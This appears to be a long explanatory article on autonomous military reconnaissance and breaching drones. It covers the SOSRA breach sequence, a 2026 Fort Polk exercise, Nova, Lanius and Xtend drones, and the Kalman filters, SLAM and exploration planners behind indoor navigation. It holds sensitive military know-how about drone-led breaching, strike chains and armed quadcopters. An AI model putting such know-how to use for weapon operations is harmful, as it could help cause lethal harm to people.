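# Autonomous reconnaissance and breaching drones: how their AI pilots work, how people supervise them, and what can go wrong

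## What reconnaissance and breaching drones are for

Reconnaissance and breaching drones are small uncrewed aircraft that go ahead of soldiers into places where the first person to enter is in the most danger. Some fly through the rooms of a building and return a map and pictures. Others drop smoke or explosives to help troops through wire, mines and trenches. People steer many of these drones by radio. Onboard software flies the rest and chooses their next moves, and companies often call this software an "AI pilot". Finding out what is in a place and watching it is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR).

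### The unknown building

Soldiers who clear a building often don't know its layout or who is inside. *Enter Building/Clear Room* (2014), a US Army drill for the infantry squad, starts with a situation in which enemy fighters and noncombatants may or may not be in the room. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that contracts with technology companies, writes in *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone* that troops clear rooms and whole villages without relevant intelligence, and that this often kills both soldiers and innocent civilians.

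A drone can carry a camera into a building before people enter, but walls weaken or block both the radio link to its pilot and the satellite signals an ordinary drone uses to find its position. In *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*, Cushman reports that Ryan Tseng, a co-founder of the American drone company Shield AI, compares the inside of a concrete building or a cave to a small battlefield under electronic warfare, where nobody can count on GPS or communications. Engineers call such places GNSS-denied (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system). To search one reliably, a drone has to work out its own position and carry on when the radio link drops.

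DARPA's *Fast Lightweight Autonomy*, a programme page from the Pentagon's research agency, breaks autonomy into sensing, perception, planning and control. In practice the pilot software runs a loop of five stages:

1. Sense. Cameras, range-finders and motion sensors take measurements.
2. Estimate. The software computes the drone's position, orientation and speed from those measurements, which engineers call state estimation.
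3. Map. It adds the walls, openings and free space around the drone to a model of the building. Position and map depend on each other, so many systems compute both together, a method known as simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.
4. Decide. A planner picks somewhere to go next and a path that avoids obstacles.
5. Act. A controller turns the path into motor speeds, the drone moves, and the sensors take new measurements.

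An error in one stage of this loop affects the stages after it. If the position estimate drifts by half a metre, the map shows the doorway in the wrong place and the planner steers the drone into the door frame. A drone can run the whole loop without a weapon and use it only to observe.

### One drone, many drones and a swarm

The word "swarm" is more useful when it refers only to drones that share information and divide a task among themselves. Press reports use it for almost any large number of drones. Thirty drones flown by thirty pilots are not a swarm in the narrower sense, however well the pilots talk to each other. A drone can also be fully autonomous without being part of a swarm.

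Most drones today are not used in swarms. *Achtung-Swarm!* (Bolen, 2025) compares them with the tanks and aircraft of the First World War, which armies spread thinly through the force for scouting and isolated attacks. Bolen, a US Army major, argues for coordinated attacks from several directions instead, and cites DARPA's OFFSET programme, which worked on swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles. Bolen presents the proposal as a work of imagination as well as history.

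The number of drones per operator is a related but different measure. One soldier might manage five drones because the drones coordinate with each other, or because each needs little attention.

### Two meanings of "breach"

In the building drill, a breach is an entry point that someone has already found or that the squad makes. The term also has a larger meaning, which the U.S. Army's current public manual, *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024), defines as breaking through an enemy obstacle or establishing a passage through it. The obstacle is typically a belt of mines and wire watched by defenders. Commanders are supposed to go around it if they can, and normally breach only as a last resort.

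A drone that maps rooms helps with the first kind of breach but does little for the second, which needs firepower, smoke and explosives in a set order. The manual's order is suppress, obscure, secure, reduce, assault (SOSRA). Troops may not start opening lanes through the obstacle (the "reduce" step) until suppression and smoke are in place and the chosen point is secure.

Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive showed how badly breaching can go. *Blocked and Bloodied* (Bajc, 2025), an article by a US Army captain, counts 518 vehicles lost, including 91 tanks, for an advance of about 20 kilometres. In the first attempt, near the village of Novodarivka, a company-sized force opened a single lane, and its wheeled vehicles bogged down in it. No support force was in position to suppress the defenders with direct fire, and two Russian tanks destroyed the column from 800 metres.

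Reconnaissance had failed before the breach began. The minefield was deeper and denser than the Ukrainians had estimated. Some drone crews found mines lying on the surface, but the drones' cameras and thermal sensors could not detect buried or stacked ones.

### The robotic breach at Fort Polk

In April 2026 a rifle company of the 101st Airborne Division tried the SOSRA sequence with machines in front at the Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana. An official video caption dates a live-fire exercise with unmanned systems there to 20 April (Veravazquez 2026, *101st Rakkasan Soldiers Integrate Unmanned Systems During Live Fire at JRTC*). The fullest account is the Army's transcript of a press call with the brigade commander, Colonel Ryan Bell (Wright 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). Bell had told the company commander to make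 the breach "uncontested" by the time the riflemen arrived.

| Step | Purpose in the manual | Who or what did it at Fort Polk |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | Keep defenders from firing on or observing the breach | Drones released from larger carrier drones struck jammers and sensors; 25 more attack drones struck bunkers and fighting positions |
| Obscure | Hide the work with smoke | A drone dropped smoke canisters |
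| Secure | Stop the enemy interfering at the breach point, by fire or by occupying the far side | Bell described no separate action; the drone strikes had to serve |
| Reduce | Open and mark lanes through the obstacle | Two drones attacked the wire; two ground robots carried charges against mines and wire |
| Assault | Seize the ground beyond | Riflemen |

According to Bell, the breach took 35 drones and a little over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages. Machines did most of the work in the first four steps. Under the manual, the breaching force also marks its lanes and, where necessary, checks them for remaining mines. Bell's description includes neither task.

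The press accounts differ in small ways. In Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026), the attack drones flew in five waves of five and some waves dropped the smoke, whereas in the transcript a modified reconnaissance drone carried it. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) credits the one-way attack drones with breaching the wire as well. Both outlets relied on Bell, so they add detail but no independent confirmation.

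Very little of the breach was autonomous. Breaking Defense reported that each drone had its own operator, and Bell said that a swarm would have saved manpower. Elsewhere in the same rotation, the brigade tried giving one soldier three drones, but it "didn't work that well". According to Bell in Wright's transcript, one operator controlled five drones in a later trial in Montana. Bell wants one operator to be able to control up to 30.

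Software did take over one part of the flying during the rotation. The brigade had found that its attack drones lost contact when they passed behind a tree line, so it worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to add terminal guidance. The operator selects a target, the drone locks on, and software flies the last part of the attack.

The main limitation of this result is that the defenders were simulated. The Russian forces in Bajc's account adapted within weeks. They deepened their standard minefields from 120 metres to 500, stacked mines to wreck clearing vehicles, and laid new mines in lanes that Ukrainian engineers had cleared. Only 3 per cent of Ukrainian fire missions included smoke, because commanders did not want to lose their own drone video, and a breach that depends on camera-guided drones involves the same trade-off. Bell also wanted sturdier ground robots that would not get stuck on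 rough terrain.

Other Army units are trying parts of the same job. In June 2026, National Guard engineers in Idaho used a drone to release a charge on a wire obstacle (U.S. Army, *Soldiers test drone-delivered breach capability*, 2026). In August, soldiers at Fort Bragg tested unmanned systems for breaching (Oliverio, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026).

### From a mock town to combat

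Autonomous indoor scouts have a separate history, which starts with Fast Lightweight Autonomy, a research programme DARPA began in 2015. Its goal was for a quadcopter of about five pounds to do all its sensing, decision-making and control on board, without GPS, a remote pilot, a radio link or a prior map. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes the second round of flights, in a mock town in Georgia. A University of Pennsylvania drone took off outdoors, flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare, looked for open rooms along a hallway, went down a stairwell and left through an open door. A team from MIT and Draper Laboratory reduced the number of sensors on its drone, trying to do as much as possible with a single camera, and had the software label cars and buildings on the drone's map. A soldier could switch on a Wi-Fi link for live pictures or collect the map after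 the flight. The release gives no failure rates, and the programme manager still expected operational systems only in the "not too distant future".

Shield AI was already selling the idea. Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, started the company in 2015 with his brother Ryan and the engineer Andrew Reiter. In November 2017, its Nova quadcopter flew through a "shoot house", a practice building for close combat, at an event in Tampa for US Special Operations Command officials. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Nova found its way around in a few minutes, where a human team might take half an hour, while it mapped the interior, sent video and detected human forms, even in the dark. The AP was an outside source, but it was reporting on a sales demonstration in an undefended building. The Defense Innovation Unit's description of the product is more modest about obstacle avoidance, listing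 only static obstacles.

The evidence for Nova's later use comes mostly from the company. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* dates Nova's operational use from 2018, and Cushman cites a company post for the claim that it has been used in combat since that year. The company acknowledges that the first Nova had too little computing power and struggled in complex three-dimensional spaces, so it built the camera-based Nova 2. In November 2023 the Chattanooga Times Free Press, also citing the company, reported that Israeli forces had used Nova 2 to look for barricaded shooters and civilian victims in buildings that Hamas had attacked. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, reports that Israeli forces explored tunnels under Gaza with Nova in October 2023. None of these accounts gives the number of successful flights or how often the drone missed someone.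 It is reasonable to believe that soldiers used Nova in combat, but how well it worked there is not publicly known.

By December 2025 Mathews was calling Nova "now-discontinued". Ryan Tseng said the company moved to a larger surveillance aircraft, the V-BAT, and to licensing its pilot software, Hivemind, because the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters is relatively small.

Other companies had meanwhile put weapons on indoor drones. In 2022 the Israeli firm Elbit Systems unveiled Lanius, a 1.25-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for seven minutes and carry a 150-gram payload. According to Lappin's *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*, it takes off, navigates and scouts by itself, and uses SLAM to find doors and windows it can fly through. Elbit said that the software could also identify hostile people, but that only a human operator could approve an attack. Elbit's page for the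 current version, *LANIUS-X*, repeats this rule and calls the drone "combat-proven" without naming a battle.

Xtend, another Israeli company, has a somewhat better documented record. Its chief executive told Reuters that it supplies indoor drones to the Israeli army (*Israeli startups make global plans after key role in war*, Cyprus Mail, 2025). The New Arab later reported that Xtend had a US contract for attack drones to help small teams, including in cities. Reports that an Xtend drone killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar remain unconfirmed; the company and the Israeli military declined to comment.

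### Looking, reporting and striking

The harm a drone can do depends more on how its output is used than on how well it flies. Nova and the DARPA quadcopters only did reconnaissance. If the software marks an occupied room as empty, soldiers may walk into an ambush or meet a frightened family they did not expect. That error is serious, but the soldiers who act on it can still see for themselves.

A drone's report can also lead to a strike by another weapon. In a 2024 test in Ukraine, a V-BAT flew through jammed airspace, spotted a Russian surface-to-air missile system and alerted Ukrainian forces, who hit it with a rocket. Mathews bases this on Ukrainian documents that Fortune reviewed, which are better evidence than a company's tally of targets found. The unarmed drone was the first link in a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A false identification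 could have killed people unless someone later in the chain caught it.

Lanius and the attack drones at Fort Polk carry their own weapons, so people may have little time to catch a mistake. Israeli forces in Gaza have also used quadcopters fitted with small arms. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), a study of those drones, discusses the argument that precise weapons could in theory spare civilians, but also raises serious concerns about civilian casualties in the campaign.

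Armies have reasons to merge these roles. At Fort Polk, Bell's battalions flew reconnaissance drones ahead to find the opposing force, then launched separate attack drones at what they found. Bell has since asked that the longer-range reconnaissance drones be able to strike any target their operators can see.

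## How a drone finds its position and maps a building

A picture of a person in a room is of little use to soldiers unless they know which room it is. To compute the drone's position indoors, the pilot software predicts how the drone has moved since the last estimate, then corrects the prediction using camera or range-finder measurements. It repeats this many times a second.

### Predicting motion

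The prediction comes from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a small package of gyroscopes and accelerometers. The gyroscopes measure how fast the drone is turning, and the accelerometers measure its acceleration mixed with the effect of gravity. The software adds up the turning rates to get the drone's orientation and uses the orientation to subtract gravity. It then sums the remaining acceleration to get velocity, and sums the velocity to get position. This doesn't need a view of the surroundings, so it works in darkness and smoke.

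Small errors grow quickly, however. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b (its bias), after t seconds the velocity is wrong by bt and the position by ½bt². A bias of 0.05 m/s², about half a per cent of gravity, puts the drone 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres off after a minute. Errors in orientation make this worse, because the software subtracts gravity in the wrong direction. A tilt error of one degree leaves 0.17 m/s² of gravity in the horizontal acceleration, which adds more than 8 metres in 10 seconds.

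In *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation*, Kok, Hol and Schön (2017) demonstrated this drift with a smartphone lying still on a table. Within 10 seconds, its computed orientation was off by a few degrees and its computed position by several metres. But over a tenth of a second, an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² causes a position error of only 0.25 mm. Inertial sensors alone can therefore track a drone's movement very well between two camera images, but not across a building.

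### Correcting the prediction

On a small drone the correction usually comes from a camera. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a door frame, and follows them from one image to the next. It uses the predicted position to compute where each point should appear in the new image. Any difference between a point's computed and actual places in the image is evidence of an error in the prediction. Engineers call the combination of camera and IMU visual-inertial odometry. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can also provide the correction. The software finds the movement that best lines up the new scan with an earlier one.

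Neither source is exact, so the software has to decide how far to move the prediction towards the measurement. The classic method is the Kalman filter, which stores an estimate together with its uncertainty. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, set out the cycle in equations equivalent to these:

```
Predict:   x_pred = A·x_old + B·u
           P_pred = A·P_old·Aᵀ + Q

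Correct:   K      = P_pred·Cᵀ·(C·P_pred·Cᵀ + R)⁻¹
           x_new  = x_pred + K·(z − C·x_pred)
           P_new  = (I − K·C)·P_pred
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The state: position, velocity and anything else the filter estimates. "Old" marks the last cycle's value, "pred" the prediction and "new" the corrected value |
| P | The uncertainty of x, as a matrix of variances and correlations |
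| u | The input that drives the prediction, here the IMU's readings |
| A, B | How the old state and the input produce the next state; A, for example, adds velocity × time to position |
| Q | The uncertainty that the prediction step adds |
| z | The camera's or lidar's measurement |
| C | Converts a state into the measurement it should produce |
| R | The uncertainty of the measurement |
| K | The Kalman gain, which sets how strongly the measurement changes the estimate |
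| I | The identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1 |
| ᵀ, ⁻¹ | The transpose and the inverse of a matrix |

This example uses single numbers in place of the matrices. Suppose the prediction puts the drone 10 metres down a corridor, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3 metres, and the lidar puts it at 10.4 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The variances are the squares of these errors, 0.09 and 0.01, so K = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. The estimate moves nine-tenths of the way to the lidar's figure, to 10.36 metres, and its typical error falls to just under 0.1 metres. If smoke raises the lidar's error to 0.9 metres, K drops to 0.1 and the estimate moves only to 10.04 metres. But a person or another piece of software has to raise R when the smoke arrives. If R stays at its clear-air value, the filter keeps giving bad measurements too much weight.

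Rotation and camera geometry don't follow straight-line equations, so most drones use a variant called the extended Kalman filter, which replaces A and C with straight-line approximations around the current estimate. These approximations are accurate only when the estimate is close to the true state. If it is far off, the corrections can push it further away, which engineers call divergence.

The state can also include the sensors' biases. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenVINS, an estimator that computes the biases of the gyroscopes and accelerometers along with position, velocity and orientation. While the camera images are good, the filter keeps estimating these biases and subtracting them. If the drone then loses its view, its position estimate still drifts, but more slowly than the raw sensor figures suggest.

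A factor graph lets the software correct earlier mistakes, which a filter that stores only the latest state can't do. The graph keeps many past positions as unknowns and treats every measurement as a link between a few of them. The software then looks for the positions that minimize the sum of rᵢ²/σᵢ², where rᵢ is the mismatch between measurement i and the positions it links, and σᵢ is that measurement's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ² gives precise measurements more weight, as in the Kalman filter.

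### Drift and loop closure

In an unknown building, the drone has to map its surroundings and find its position in them at the same time, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Researchers formulated this problem in the late 1980s and first solved it with one large Kalman filter that held the robot's position and every landmark. For N landmarks on a flat floor, the uncertainty matrix has (3 + 2N)² entries, so with 1,000 landmarks the filter has to update about four million numbers at every step. According to Gammelli and colleagues, graph methods replaced this approach from the mid-2000s because each measurement involves only a few unknowns and most of the matrix is zero. The survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) described how industry was steadily adopting the technology.

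SLAM accumulates small errors, called drift, because each position estimate builds on the one before it. Over long distances, heading errors distort the map most. If the heading estimate is wrong by 2 degrees from the start of a 50-metre corridor, the map places the far end 50 × sin 2°, or about 1.7 metres, to one side of its true position. That is more than the width of an ordinary door, so the map could show an opening where soldiers will find a wall. If the error instead grows evenly from zero to 2 degrees along the corridor, the displacement is about half as large.

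The drone can often keep flying safely as its position estimate drifts, because it avoids nearby obstacles using recent measurements, which shift with the estimate. Problems arise when it returns to a doorway it mapped several minutes earlier, or when people use the map to choose where to go in.

The main way to correct accumulated error is loop closure, in which the software recognises that the drone has returned to a place it visited before. The software condenses each view into a compact description, searches its records for similar ones, and checks whether the geometry of the two views matches. If so, it links the current and earlier positions and recomputes the whole path, which spreads the error along the route. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Tsintotas, Bampis and Gasteratos, 2022) surveys methods that recognise revisited places from images alone.

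Loop closure has two weaknesses in a building search. A drone that enters at one end and leaves at the other may never revisit anything, so it gets no correction. Offices, hotels and apartment blocks are also full of corridors that look alike, and if the software matches the third floor to the second, it merges them on the map. Gammelli and colleagues note that designers often set a strict threshold for matches for this reason and accept that the software will miss some real ones.

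### Storing the building as voxels

A list of landmarks is enough for a drone to work out its position, but it leaves out most surfaces, so a planner can't rely on it to avoid obstacles such as tables. Many systems therefore divide the space into small cubes, or voxels, and store the probability that each one contains something solid. When a depth camera measures the distance to a wall, the software lowers the probability for every voxel between the camera and the wall and raises it for the voxel where the wall is. Voxels that no measurement has reached stay unknown.

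The number of voxels rises quickly with detail. A floor 40 by 25 by 3 metres, mapped at a resolution of 5 centimetres, needs 800 × 500 × 60 = 24 million voxels. Halving the voxel width to 2.5 centimetres multiplies that by eight, to 192 million. Simple drones use a flat floor plan because it needs only 400,000 cells to cover the same area at 5 centimetres. However, a flat plan can't show both a table top and the gap beneath it.

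D'Angelo and colleagues saved memory by using OctoMap, a format that merges neighbouring voxels with the same content into larger blocks. Shield AI's Nova 2, which maps at a resolution of 5 centimetres, saves memory by storing finished sections of the map on disk. It sends the operator compressed floor-plan slices instead of the full model.

### Nova 2

Shield AI has published an engineer's account of what went wrong during the development of its Nova 2 drone. The first Nova had one camera and a lidar that scanned in a flat plane. The company fitted Nova 2 with 15 cameras and a computer ten times as capable, then found that the drone had 30 to 40 times as much data to process, or three to four times as much for each unit of computing power.

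Early prototypes planned only once or twice every 10 seconds. At a walking pace of 1 metre per second, a drone flies 5 to 10 metres between plans, which is longer than many rooms. The engineers spent months moving work from the main processor to the graphics processor. By the end, the software used four colour-and-depth cameras and five depth-only cameras. It estimated the full state 10 times a second (every 10 centimetres at the same walking pace), planned the immediate path 20 times a second (every 5 centimetres) and chose the overall route twice a second (every 50 centimetres).

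Gammelli and colleagues describe an example quadcopter with update rates in the usual range. Its planner runs at about 10 Hz and its 3D map updates at about 2 Hz. Its flight controller runs at around 200 Hz, using inertial readings that may arrive 1,000 times a second. This fast inner loop keeps the aircraft level between updates from the slower stages.

### What Nova 2's faults do in flight

The company does not say how often any of these faults caused a crash and gives no figure for Nova 2's position error, but it describes the causes in enough detail to work out the consequences.

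**Poor visual texture.** Prototypes with one colour camera and one depth camera often lost track of their position in places with little visual detail. A blank white wall has no points to track, so the drone has to rely on its inertial sensors, and its position estimate starts to drift within seconds. Extra cameras help if at least one faces something distinctive.

D'Angelo and colleagues measured this problem using a drone that drops markers on the floor or dabs marks on the wall with a sponge when its position estimate deteriorates. In 900 simulated flights along a featureless corridor, the position error exceeded 1.5 metres in 34 per cent. The share was 76 per cent at 3 metres per second without any marks, and 4 per cent at half a metre per second with both kinds. Slowing from 3 metres per second to 1 made no significant difference. Slowing helped only at half a metre per second, at which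 the drone takes 100 seconds to cover 50 metres. In a real corridor lined with white cloth, the marks cut the average error from 1.52 metres to 0.99, based on five flights with marks and five without. An external motion-capture system steered the drone in those flights, so they don't show whether it could have flown on its own estimate.

**Long tunnels.** Measurements of smooth side walls fix a drone's position across a tunnel but not along it, because every cross-section looks the same. The equations above show this if one rearranges the last of them:

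P_new⁻¹ = Cᵀ·R⁻¹·C + P_pred⁻¹

The left side measures how much information the filter has. D'Angelo and colleagues compute an equivalent matrix, take the part that concerns position and extract its three eigenvalues, which measure the information in three perpendicular directions. In a smooth tunnel, one of these eigenvalues falls, and the map may then come out too long or too short, with side rooms at the wrong distance from the entrance. Shield AI says it adapted its planning to cope with tunnels but doesn't explain how.

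Glass can mislead a depth camera, which may measure the room behind a pane, or a reflection in it, instead of the pane itself. If the camera measures the room behind, the voxel map shows free space where the glass is, and the planner can send the drone into it. If it measures a reflection, the map gains a room that does not exist. Nova 2 uses colour images to fill holes in its depth data, which helps in complex scenes but adds guesses to the map. Shield AI lists reflections among the problems that remained, and again adapted the planner.

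Electric currents inside the drone disturbed its magnetic compass by more than 20 degrees when the software did not account for them. An uncorrected heading error of 20 degrees displaces the map by 17 metres by the far end of the 50-metre corridor. The engineers switched off separate power circuits to measure their effects on the compass, then had the software subtract the disturbance during flight.

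In extreme desert heat, the processor slowed down to avoid overheating. The software then tracked fewer visual features, so each correction was based on less evidence and drift became more likely. Shield AI accepted this as better than a complete failure.

Every 80 to 100 seconds, all of the drone's critical processes stopped for one second. The engineers eventually traced the fault to the disk, whose fast cache filled up and had to be emptied into slower storage. During each stall the drone misses about 10 state estimates and 20 local plans, and at 1 metre per second it travels a metre without checking for obstacles. A person could step into its path, or the view could change so much that the software no longer finds the points it was tracking. Inertial drift is a smaller danger, since an accelerometer bias of 0.05 m/s² adds only 2.5 centimetres of position error in a second. A ten-minute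 flight would include six or seven stalls, but a one-minute test could miss the fault.

### Cheap drones with the software on the ground

Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue*. Their University of Bonn team used unmodified consumer drones from the Chinese maker DJI and ran the position software as an Android app on each drone's remote control. A ground station combined the images from several drones into one 3D map.

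DJI's software doesn't provide the drones' raw inertial readings, only their orientation and their velocity rounded to 0.1 m/s. A velocity error of 0.1 m/s adds a metre of drift every 10 seconds. The Bonn team therefore based their filter's prediction step on the assumption that the drone keeps its current velocity. The filter then treats the rounded figures as uncertain measurements, alongside the camera images.

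On average, the drone started moving 496 milliseconds after the operator's command, and the operator saw the movement on screen 839 milliseconds after the command. This delay makes direct steering impractical, so the operator moves a virtual target and the software flies the drone to it.

In five repeated flights to five targets, the drone stayed within 4.7 centimetres of its target on average. The team measured this distance using the drone's own position estimate, so the result doesn't account for any drift in that estimate. The doorway test compared the software's estimates with a real door, which was 1.25 metres wide. The software estimated its width at anything from 0.78 to 1.38 metres, and the drone's obstacle sensors become unreliable closer than half a metre. The drone still flew through the middle, because the software kept updating the door's position during the approach. The operator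 had to trigger the manoeuvre by hand.

To check the map's accuracy, the team compared an outdoor reconstruction with a lidar survey. The average distance between them was 8 centimetres with a cut-off at half a metre, and 13.5 centimetres with a cut-off at one metre. That is accurate enough to show a rescue team the shape of a place, but the result may not hold in bare corridors. The larger obstacle to military use is the radio link, because a Bonn drone loses its position software as soon as the signal drops. Nova 2 carries its pilot software on board and can continue without a link.

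### Smoke, darkness and dust

Darkness is the easiest of the three to handle. Nova 2 carries infrared lamps, whose light is visible to its cameras but not to people. Lamps are much less helpful in haze, because the particles reflect the light back into the camera. The drone's own propellers can lift dust off the floor, and smoke is part of the breaching sequence.

Smoke also degrades lidar. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), a wheeled robot drove through dense smoke outdoors, and a leading lidar method failed at once, with an average position error of 12.8 metres. A method that combined lidar with radar kept the error to 0.55 metres, because radar's much longer wavelengths pass through smoke. In *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2025), Michalczyk put a cheap radar on a small drone with a credit-card-sized computer. In dense artificial fog, a camera-based position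 estimate diverged almost immediately, while the radar-based one kept working.

But radar returns are sparse and noisy, so a drone that keeps its position by radar may still produce a poor map. In *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) found that their radars returned only scattered points in a tunnel whose shape the lidar showed clearly. Their software uses both. To detect a failing sensor, it runs one filter on all the sensors and several others that each leave one out. If leaving out a sensor changes the estimate too much, the software temporarily excludes that sensor. This deals with the problem of a fixed R, and in clear air it reduced the position error by 27 per cent compared with a single combined filter. The test vehicle was again a ground robot, which can stop when its estimate fails,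 while a drone has to hold itself in the air.

Other teams have tried different sensors. *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) presents a system that replaces the ordinary camera with a thermal one, which can see through smoke. Lindahl (2026) reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Super Odometry relies on internal motion sensors when visibility is lost, and that it kept robots moving through smoke, in low light and on stairs. Mukherjee and colleagues consider Super Odometry's sensitivity to inertial drift a weakness, which is consistent with position error growing as ½bt².

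Ultrasound may be the cheapest option. *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-centimetre drone, built for about $400, that detects obstacles by their ultrasonic echoes, using a neural network to pick the echoes out of the propeller noise. It crossed an indoor obstacle course without a collision in all 20 flights in near-darkness, 18 of 20 in dense fog, 15 of 20 in artificial snow and 17 of 22 among transparent plastic walls. The forward sensors reach only 1.66 metres and the drone builds no map, so it could cross a smoke-filled room but could not provide the room's layout.

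## How a drone chooses where to look next

A drone that explores a building by itself has to update its choice of next viewpoint whenever the map changes, often several times a second, and every choice uses battery. *From Photons to Physics* (Teikari, Jarrell and colleagues, 2025), a review of indoor inspection drones, describes a trade-off between computing power, weight and flight time. The 29-gram Crazyflie flies for 7 minutes and has very little computing power. The Skydio X10 has a powerful computer and flies for 40 minutes, but it weighs 2.1 kilograms. At 1 metre per second, the Crazyflie can fly 420 metres in its seven minutes, so it can go at most 210 metres into a building if it has to come back the same way. If it visits the rooms in a poor order, it runs out of battery before it has seen the whole building.

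### Frontier exploration

Much of the later work builds on a method that the roboticist Brian Yamauchi published in 1997. It sends the robot to frontiers, the boundaries between space it has mapped as free and space it has not yet seen:

1. Label every cell of the map as free, occupied or unknown.
2. Find every free cell that touches an unknown one. These are the frontier cells.
3. Join neighbouring frontier cells into regions and discard very small regions.
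4. Plan a path to the nearest region and follow it, steering around unexpected obstacles.
5. Update the map and return to step 2. Stop when no reachable region is left.

The web page *Frontier-Based Exploration* shows a wheeled robot using this method in a cluttered office. The robot started in the hallway, went through a doorway and explored the whole office before returning to the hallway to continue. It finished the office first without a rule telling it to, because the nearest frontier was usually in the room it was already in.

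A drone that flies to the nearest frontier may find almost nothing behind it. In *Efficient Autonomous Exploration Planning of Large Scale 3D-Environments*, Selin, Tiger and colleagues (2019) add that frontier exploration is slow to finish a large building because the robot keeps moving back and forth between regions.

### Next-best-view planning

Next-best-view planning compares possible viewpoints by how much each would reveal. Researchers in computer vision first used it to place a camera around an object. In *Navigation Strategies for Exploring Indoor Environments* (2002), González-Baños and Latombe adapted it for a robot that moves through the scene. Their software picks random positions in the free space near the edge of the map. It rejects any position the robot can't reach safely, and any from which the robot would see too little of the mapped area to line up a new scan with the map.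 It then scores the remaining positions and sends the robot to the best one.

The main part of the score is the expected information gain. According to *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* (2025), planners can estimate this as the expected drop in entropy, for example by counting the unknown voxels in view. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a voxel that is occupied with probability p, it is:

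H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

A voxel the drone has never seen, with an occupancy probability of p = 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is almost certainly free, with p = 0.02, has 0.14 bits. Most of the possible information gain is therefore in the unknown voxels, so counting them is a good shortcut for estimating it.

However, the planner has no data on what is behind the edge of the map. González-Baños and Latombe's software treats the edge as transparent and counts everything up to the next known wall or the sensor's maximum range toward the expected gain. If there is an unseen wall just behind the edge, the real gain is much smaller than estimated.

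### Weighing gain against distance

González-Baños and Latombe reduce the value of distant viewpoints with a formula that Selin and colleagues later used in three dimensions:

U = gain × exp(−λ × distance)

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much distance counts. Suppose a doorway 4 metres away would reveal 30 m³ and the end of a corridor 15 metres away would reveal 60 m³.

| λ, per metre | Doorway | Corridor end | Drone goes to |
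|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 × e^(−0.4) = 20.1 | 60 × e^(−1.5) = 13.4 | Doorway |
| 0.05 | 30 × e^(−0.2) = 24.6 | 60 × e^(−0.75) = 28.3 | Corridor end |

The two scores are equal at λ = ln 2 / 11, or about 0.063. A viewpoint loses half its value every ln 2 / λ metres, which is 6.9 metres at λ = 0.1 and 13.9 metres at λ = 0.05.

Whoever sets λ makes a tactical decision, perhaps without realising it. A high value makes the drone finish nearby rooms before it goes deeper, which suits soldiers following close behind. A low value makes it outline the whole building quickly and leave gaps to fill later. If the drone is lost after two minutes, λ may determine which rooms the soldiers have on their map. Selin and colleagues report that λ has to be tuned for every environment, typically over several attempts, which soldiers outside an unknown building don't have.

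λ can also make a drone stop too early. Many next-best-view planners end the search when no viewpoint scores above a threshold. Selin and colleagues' default settings were λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 2. With those values the corridor end scores 60 × e^(−7.5) = 0.03, so a planner that relied on this rule alone could declare the building finished with 60 m³ still unseen.

Selin and colleagues' planner avoids this by storing promising viewpoints found earlier and sending the drone back to them when nothing nearby scores well. In a simulated maze, the drone reached the second half after 400 seconds. Without the stored viewpoints, it took 600 seconds at a low λ and never left the first half at a high λ. *OmniPlanner* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated caves, where an older next-best-view planner did not reach full coverage, while a planner that could send the drone to distant parts of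 the map kept making progress.

### Why flat frontiers did not work for Nova 2

Shield AI used frontier exploration on flat floor plans but dropped it when it built the camera-based Nova 2. Its engineers write that the method "didn't scale to 3D". They replaced it with biased sampling, which draws more candidate viewpoints from some places than others, and ranked the candidates by expected information gain. They don't explain why the earlier method didn't scale, but the geometry suggests likely reasons.

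On a flat plan with 5-centimetre cells, the frontier across a doorway 1 metre wide is a line of 20 cells. In three dimensions, if the doorway is 2 metres high, the frontier is a sheet of 800 cells. Tables and shelves also hide pockets of space above, below and behind them, so a furnished room has many small frontiers that a flat plan does not show. Choosing a viewpoint is also harder, because a depth camera has to be at the right height and face the right way, while a lidar that scans all round in a flat plane only needs a position on the floor.

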